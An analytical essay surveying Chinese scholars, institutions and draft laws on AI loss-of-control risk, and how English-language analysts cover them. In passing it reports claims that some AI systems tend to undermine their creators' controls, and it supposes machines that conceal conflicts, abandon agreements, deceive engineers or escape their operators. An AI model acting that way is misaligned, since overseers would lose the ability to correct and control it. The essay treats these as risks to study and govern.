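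Yang Yaodong, who signed the Beijing statement and leads Peking University's alignment and interaction lab, would be an obvious person to do the research. Zhao, by contrast, thinks value alignment is hopeless for a self-aware machine.

The fourth dialogue, in Shanghai in July 2025, gave Zhao's pessimism some support. Its signatories said that some current systems already show the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' controls, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. But nobody has shown that those systems are self-aware in Zhao's sense, which counts against his account of where the danger starts. The signatories also concluded that researchers should try harder, and asked for systems that are safe by design.

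### Adaptable rules and contracts with machines

Xue's institute, Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, studies many of the same questions as the dialogues. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Ethics and Governance* (2026), it lists extreme risks, incentives for safety investment and red lines among its research topics. It also works on "agile governance", meaning rules and institutions that can adapt as the technology changes. This is close to Duan's theory of provisional norms, with more attention to which institutions would revise the norms.

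In his July interview, Xue said that humanity must keep ultimate control over AI. He argued that China, as one of the leading countries in AI, now has a responsibility to explore the way forward, as leading countries did in earlier industrial revolutions. He presented the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China initiated, as a complement to the United Nations. He was speaking to the Communist Party's newspaper, so his praise for China's leadership is unsurprising. Even his concern about loss of control matched official language, since Xi Jinping had called earlier that month for measures to prevent it.

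Fudan's remedy is more unusual. Yang Qingfeng's team released *Superintelligence: A Minority Report* in April 2025, which covered technical and philosophical responses but only sketched an ethical one. The 2026 report develops the ethical response by proposing "intelligent contracts" between people and machines. According to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *"Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI" Officially Released* (2026), these contracts would monitor "ethical frictions", suspend any conflict they found and refer it to people. A committee representing different interests would ensure that people make the final decision.

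The scheme relies on a four-valued logic. In the best-known such logic, a statement can be true, false, both or neither, so a computer can record a contradiction without drawing absurd conclusions from it. Suppose a care robot has promised an old man privacy and promised his daughter that it will report any fall. He falls, gets up unhurt and asks the robot to keep quiet. Its promises now require it both to tell her and not to tell her. A robot using a scheme like Fudan's would mark the conflict and ask a person to decide.

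The team also proposes an "Ethicist AI" to draw up the contracts. One part would detect values, another would arbitrate conflicts, and a "self-correction loop" would adjust the system. That loop would need limits, or it might cross the Beijing line against machines improving themselves without human approval.

All this seems workable for care robots but much less convincing for superintelligence, because the machine would have to report its conflicts honestly and then wait for an answer. Yang and colleagues observe that a state may abandon an agreement made out of necessity once it becomes strong enough. They call their proposal a "positive" contract, one that does not begin from a state of nature, but a much stronger machine could still abandon it, as Zhao would expect.

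### Access to officials

Xue probably has the most direct route to government. Singer and colleagues describe him as an important outside adviser to the State Council. He also chaired a science ministry advisory body that published ethical norms for AI in 2021, including a call to keep AI under human control.

The dialogues also gave other scientists access to senior Chinese officials. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) reports that participants presented their red lines to these officials after the Beijing meeting, and that the officials responded with enthusiasm. That account comes from the organisers, and officials can show enthusiasm at a meeting without committing to much.

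Zeng has briefed the UN Security Council and served on the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, and he sits on a Chinese national committee for AI governance. He also directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which Singer and colleagues say appears to run safety evaluations of Chinese models. In a separate paper, Zeng, Guan and colleagues argue for red lines that bind the people and organisations behind advanced AI as well as the systems themselves.

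Influence is hard to trace even when the words match. At the Security Council in July 2023, China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said that mankind must be able to press the "stop button" at critical moments. Duan's essay asking how humanity could do this came out in 2024. Duan may have been taking up an official theme, or both men may have used a common phrase.

### Duan's part in the joint reports

The World Internet Conference's *Leads of AI Safety and Governance Promotion Program* (2025) lists Duan and Yang Yaodong among 12 invited experts, led by Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. The list still gives Duan's post as director of the Institute of Philosophy's department of philosophy of science and technology, so he seems to have kept it until at least July 2025.

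The programme's report, published later that year, proposes a global framework for AI safety centred on the United Nations. Zeng and colleagues want countries to prepare for major risks, share access to AI more equally, and agree on who is responsible for what. They also criticise export controls and technological blockades as zero-sum thinking that makes cooperation harder. Duan shares their concern about countries that fall behind, but so do many others who write about AI governance in China.

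His name appears in a list that combines programme members, invited experts and people who supplied material or comments. He is not in the separate 14-person writing group. He may have written a passage, commented on a draft or only attended meetings, and the list does not show whether he endorsed the recommendations.

Fudan's 2026 report raises the same difficulty. A team of 12 wrote it, and Duan and Zhang Ping were among its nine expert advisers. In their introduction, Yang and colleagues cite Zhao, who was not an adviser, and give Zhang Ping's view of liability in a footnote, but they do not cite Duan.

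### Associations and signatures

Signing a statement is better evidence of agreement than being on an expert list. The published lists for the first four International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) include neither Duan Weiwen nor Zhao Tingyang, and no signatory gives a CASS affiliation. (Isabella Duan, who signed in Venice and Shanghai, is a researcher at the Safe AI Forum, which runs the dialogues.) IDAIS lists Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin at all four dialogues, Zeng at the first three, Xue at the last three and Yang Yaodong at two. Two Fudan scholars, Gao Qiqi and Pan Xudong, signed in Shanghai.

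*Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), published by Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences, lists only a few of the signatories from the fifth meeting, so it does not show whether anyone from CASS signed.

Most participants were computer scientists or governance specialists, but philosophers could take part. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes on existential risk, signed in Beijing. The Berggruen Institute, where Duan had been a fellow, helped to host the Venice meeting, so he had at least one connection to the organisers. There is no public record of whether they invited him.

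CASS is also not among the known institutional members of the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. DigiChina, a Stanford-based project on Chinese technology policy, lists eight member institutions in *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025). They include Tsinghua, Peking University and the Institute of Automation, which belongs to CAS, not CASS. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance named the same eight in July 2026.

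The association mainly represents China abroad and, when it began, had no visible staff or budget of its own. Its members are largely technical institutes and industry think tanks, so it is not surprising that no philosophy institute is among them. Zeng's Beijing institute was not on the list either, although Zeng takes part through CAS. The website also named ten individual experts, and the list of member institutions is not enough to tell whether any particular CASS scholar contributes.

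The national science and technology ethics society is much closer to Duan's field. It began work at Fudan on 27 November 2026, four years after a government directive called for such a body. Its first president is Mei Hong, a member of CAS, and it will work on ethical norms, professional advice and training. Xinhua's *China establishes national sci-tech ethics society to promote responsible innovation* (2026) quotes Jiang Xiaojuan, a professor at the University of CASS, in support of the society, but names no officer apart from Mei, so it is unclear whether Duan or any other CASS philosopher has a role.

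## How analysts writing in English describe them

Concordia AI does not name Duan, Zhao or the Institute of Philosophy in the 107-slide May 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China*. It mentions CASS only for the draft AI law that the academy's legal scholars wrote. The omission is little evidence of a judgement on the philosophers, because Concordia AI also left out Zeng Yi, who had briefed the UN Security Council on human extinction ten months earlier.

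### Whom Concordia AI counts as an expert

The May 2024 edition was an update, mostly on events since October 2023. Zhao's essay on superintelligence had been available in English for almost six years by then, and his book on AI had come out in 2022, so both predated that period.

Essayists could not qualify for the survey's list of 11 research groups, and even among technical researchers, small changes in the rules affect who is included. Concordia AI listed 13 groups in October 2023. It then raised the requirement to three frontier safety papers in a year, so a group could have fallen off the list while publishing as much as before. It dropped five groups, merged two at Tsinghua and added four. It counted only papers on frontier models, and acknowledged that this excluded many safety papers on smaller ones.

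The section on expert views is a better test because it has no such threshold. Concordia AI organised it around four developments: the Beijing red lines, minimum spending on safety, the biological risks of AI, and warnings in Communist Party venues. It named signatories of the red lines such as Xue Lan and Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs. It cited the investor Kai-Fu Lee, among others, on spending, and Zhang Weiwen, who directs a biosafety centre at Tianjin University, on biological risks. Its examples of warnings in Party venues came from two computer scientists. Gao Wen, who had lectured Xi Jinping and other leaders on AI in 2018, wrote about human extinction in two Party newspapers. Zhu Songchun, who directs an institute for general AI in Beijing, spoke to delegates of China's top political advisory body.

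Most of these people run organizations or advise people in power, but their ideas were not always technical. Zhu wanted to give AGI a value system and create a "heart" in the machine, a proposal as philosophical as anything in Duan's writing. Zhao had already argued that values would not restrain a self-aware machine, an objection that would have been relevant to include alongside Zhu's speech.

The previous edition suggests that Zhao was early to worry about AI. In its executive summary, reproduced in the forum post *New report on the state of AI safety in China* (2023), Concordia AI dates the first worries among leading Chinese experts to 2016 but describes them as rare. More academics took up the subject after OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in 2020. Concordia AI also describes "bottom-line thinking" (底线思维), a Chinese idea similar to the precautionary principle in European policy,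 as a distinctive contribution to the debate. Zhao's rule against developing technology that could destroy humanity is a strict version of the same caution.

The omissions of May 2024 don't show that later editions left out the same things. The archive of Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, lists one in July 2026, with an interactive website, after two years in which the field had changed a great deal.

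Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #24*, from late 2025, also covered the World Internet Conference report to which Duan contributed. It names the report's two leaders, Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and mentions around 40 contributing experts without naming any of them, including Duan. The Duan Yawen mentioned in the issue is a research manager at Concordia AI who contributed to a paper on AI deception, not the CASS philosopher.

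### The draft AI law

The same issue devotes a full item to another CASS scholar, Zhou Hui, deputy director of the office for cyber and information law at the Institute of Law. Zhou leads the group that drafted the academy's "model law" on AI. The group released the first version in August 2023, the second in April 2024 and the third in March 2025. Scholars write model laws, which have no legal force, in the hope that legislators will borrow from them.

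The first version centres on a "negative list" of AI products and services that need a government permit. According to DigiChina's *Translation* (2023), a company would have to apply before developing a listed product, not just before selling it. It would need specialists in safety and human supervision, an ethics review system and an emergency plan. A new National AI Office would have ten working days for a first check, then 45 days to decide, with a possible extension of ten. If a later upgrade changed the risks, the company would have to apply again. A company that skipped the permit could be fined up to 4 per cent of its previous year's revenue. Providers of unlisted products would only have to file some information within ten working days of launch.

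Several provisions bear on loss of control:

- People must be able to supervise and control AI continuously.
- Providers of listed systems must ensure that people can intervene or take over at any time while a system is running automatically.
- Developers of foundation models, the large general models on which others build products, must set up a mainly external body to supervise their work.
- The government must monitor AI risks, issue warnings and prepare emergency responses.

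The permit is a legal threshold of the kind Duan recommends, and the draft at least identifies who would set it. The National AI Office would weigh a system's economic and social importance and the harm that could follow if someone attacked, tampered with, destroyed, stole or misused it. This criterion is less satisfactory, because it does not clearly cover a model that escaped its operators' control with no attacker involved. The drafters may have meant to include that case, but they described the danger in terms of security.

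Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1* (2023) reads the draft more generously, treating the prevention of loss of control as one of the conditions for a permit. It cites the clauses on human supervision and on "safe and controllable" technical measures. The draft never uses the phrase "loss of control", and a company could probably meet those clauses with ordinary engineering safeguards. The duty to let people take over a running system is better evidence for Concordia AI's reading, although even that duty assumes that the system will allow the takeover.

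DigiChina invited five people to comment on the draft. In *Forum*, Webster and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI (not the law's main drafter, also named Zhou) set out its context and its approach to risk. Zhou saw the provisions on foundation models and human control as further evidence that Chinese and foreign experts were converging on frontier risk. Johanna Costigan, a writer and editor, admired the draft for nearly the opposite reason, contrasting it with the 2023 Western open letters on pausing AI and on extinction, which she thought distracted people from harms AI was already causing.

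They could disagree this much because different parts of the draft support each of their views. Most of it concerns ordinary matters like discrimination, explanations to users, consumer rights and support for the industry, but a few clauses would matter a great deal if a system became hard to control. Costigan is right about the balance of the text, but with those clauses it does not ignore the dangers raised in the letters she criticised.

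Other contributors doubted that the proposed system would work. Jason Zhou pointed out that the draft does not explain how officials would compile the negative list. Mingli Shi warned that the new office might become one more regulator competing for authority, a situation that a Chinese saying describes as "nine dragons governing water". She thought the office would need real powers to investigate and enforce, and that other agencies would have to lose some of theirs.

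The attention that the draft received in English came partly from Concordia AI, which organised the translation that DigiChina published, analysed the draft in its own newsletter and supplied one of the forum's five commentators. DigiChina added the other four and a careful introduction. The two organisations therefore did not discover CASS independently. Duan and Zhao do not appear in the forum or the translation, as one would expect in a discussion of a legal text. DigiChina has published much else, so their absence here does not show how interested it is in them.

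### Zhou Hui's safety valve

In a long journal essay that Concordia AI covered in 2025, Zhou Hui argued that a future superintelligence could threaten human survival. He therefore proposed a "safety valve" in the law that would let the State Council suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI technologies, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. He also rejected the idea that China could develop AI first and regulate it later.

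Duan asks how humanity could press a "stop" button, and Zhou comes closer than anyone else at CASS to giving that button a legal form, by proposing who in China should have the right to press it. Such a power would be most useful before training or release, when officials are dealing with a company. Once a system could resist its operators, an order from the State Council would not be enough. Zhou's proposal also covers only China, whereas Duan and Zhao both want international arrangements.

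The draft law's chances of passing are uncertain. Webster and Zhou's forum describes a discouraging precedent. In 2005, a team that included the CASS scholar Zhou Hanhua drafted a personal information law at a government office's request. The project then stalled for years, and little of that draft is visible in the law that took effect in 2021. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* (2025) found that the government's 2025 legislative plans kept AI on the agenda but did not make a comprehensive AI law a priority. Zhou Hui himself acknowledged that Chinese lawyers disagreed about whether one was needed.

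His team has continued anyway. The third version, *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, keeps the negative list. It also protects whistleblowers who report serious dangers or falsified safety assessments, and requires public bodies that develop or use AI to set up ethics reviews. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* called this version influential as an expert recommendation, but stressed that it was not an official draft.

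A group under Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law published a rival to the CASS draft in March 2024. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated this scholars' draft as *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, and English-speaking readers can easily mistake the translation for the CASS text. Officials from the legislature, the internet regulator and two ministries attended a meeting about Zhang's draft.

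### Zhao as "the Bostrom of China?"

Zhao's reception in English began differently. In June 2018 Ding devoted an issue of his newsletter to the superintelligence essay, asking in the headline whether Zhao was "The Bostrom of China?" Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who then directed the Oxford institute where Ding worked, had brought the dangers of superintelligence to a wide audience with a book in 2014.

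Ding called the essay an important contribution to the discussion of both near-term and long-term safety. He also used it to rebut the "fiction" that nobody in China was discussing AI ethics. One essay is enough to refute that claim, but it doesn't show how many people there were discussing the subject.

The question mark in the headline is justified. Both philosophers see superintelligence as a threat to human existence, and both came to the subject from other parts of philosophy, but they disagree about the source of the danger. Bostrom holds that an extremely intelligent machine could pursue almost any goal, so it could destroy people while making paper clips, even if it were not self-aware. Zhao thinks the danger comes entirely from self-awareness. Readers may also take the headline to mean that Zhao founded a school of AI safety research, as Bostrom helped to do, but Ding offers no evidence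 of that.

Ding had never heard of Zhao until a friend passed him the essay. When he asked a professor of political philosophy about Zhao's standing, she replied that Zhao was known in China as a very influential and insightful philosopher. English-speaking AI researchers therefore learned of him by chance. If the friend had not forwarded the essay, a search of English-language work on Chinese AI safety in 2018 might not have turned up his name.

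### The China Media Project's warning

Even when analysts cover a Chinese text on AI safety, they may misread it. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, warned in July 2025 against assuming that China and the West mean the same thing by "AI safety". He was responding partly to Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, who had written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." He also criticised Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer, researchers at the Carnegie Endowment.

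Singer had pointed to a safety pledge that major Chinese AI companies signed in December 2024, and saw a strong similarity with foreign thinking about catastrophic risk. Colville compared the pledge with standards that the internet regulator released the following March. These require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, update it monthly and guard against 31 main risks. Violations of "core socialist values", including threats to national unity, are listed first. Ten of the pledge's 17 signatories had contributed to the standards.

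Colville then asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural preservation programmes. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek recommended none and praised the government's work instead. Alibaba's model named some but also promoted official efforts.

This is good evidence that Chinese companies must treat political censorship as part of safety, but weaker evidence about whether they also care about loss of control. A company can censor its chatbot and still worry that a later model will deceive its engineers. The overlap between the signatories and the contributors to the standards doesn't settle what the companies meant by the pledge, because they had little choice about following the regulator's standards.

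The analysts can also reply that they already separate the two senses of *anquan*. Concordia AI does so at the start of its 2024 survey, and its findings often support Colville. It described a national standard of February 2024 as mainly about content, with precise tests. For example, developers had to check at least 4,000 samples of their training data, and 96 per cent had to comply. The standard also mentioned deception and self-replication but contained no concrete measures against them. In 2025, Concordia AI reviewed Alibaba's safety practices and found that they dealt mostly with Chinese rules, with no discussion of catastrophic risks.

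The Carnegie Endowment (2024) likewise distinguishes security and sovereign control over AI from the technical safety of AI systems. It traces the first hint of frontier safety in Chinese policy discussion to the science ministry's 2021 ethical norms, but adds that these were non-binding guidance from one ministry and did not necessarily represent the leadership's views. Colville's warning therefore applies better to Clark's one-line summary than to the detailed work of Concordia AI or Carnegie.

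The CASS draft law would require human control of AI and also forbid AI to generate content that incites subversion or damages the national image. An analyst who quoted only the first requirement would make the draft look much more like a Western safety proposal than it is. Duan and Zhao's arguments about stop buttons and self-aware machines are easier to interpret because they don't depend on political censorship.

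### Why the philosophers receive less attention

Most of the gap is probably due to scope. Analysts of Chinese AI usually want to know what the government will do, what companies are building or what leading scientists fear. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), for example, presented the launch of the China AI Safety and Development Association as critical evidence about China's approach. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collected public statements by "major technical and policy leaders" in both countries, so a philosopher would be included only if they counted as a technical or policy leader.

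*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a post on the newsletter Logogram, argues that intellectual leaders help to inspire and frame Chinese policy, so their comments can offer clues about what will happen. That would be a good reason to read Zhao, but the post discusses three scientists, Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo. It was the first of a planned series, and scientists were a sensible place to begin, though the choice follows the same habit.

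The language barrier only partly explains which Chinese writers these analysts discuss. DigiChina works mainly by translating and analysing Chinese sources, and Concordia AI, which is based in Beijing, publishes translations of Chinese experts alongside its advisory work. Zhao's essay was already available in English. The barrier matters more for readers who don't know Chinese. They depend on a small number of translators, so most of them will never hear of a writer those translators pass over. The translators also read one another's work. Ding, who introduced Zhao, later recommended Concordia AI's survey, and Concordia AI translated the CASS law for DigiChina.

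The essay form is not much of an obstacle to coverage either. Concordia AI's newsletter gave full items to Zhou Hui's essay and to one by Lu Chuanying, an international relations scholar at Tongji University in Shanghai. Lu argued that China should treat existential risk from AI as a matter of national security and consider an institution like the American AI safety institute. Both men made proposals that a ministry could adopt within a few years, unlike Zhao's world system. Duan's case is harder to explain, because he recommends warning systems and a special AI zone, which are practical enough for a policy newsletter.

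The remaining explanation is that the philosophers have little influence on AI policy. In 2023 Concordia AI described CASS as a prominent and influential think tank, but not one generally considered a key actor in Chinese AI policymaking. The same may well be true of Duan and Zhao. But the remark appears in a footnote to an article about the CASS draft law, so the newsletter covered the lawyers despite their modest policy role. Editors looking for proposals that officials could use would probably pass over *tianxia* even if many members of the State Council had read about it.
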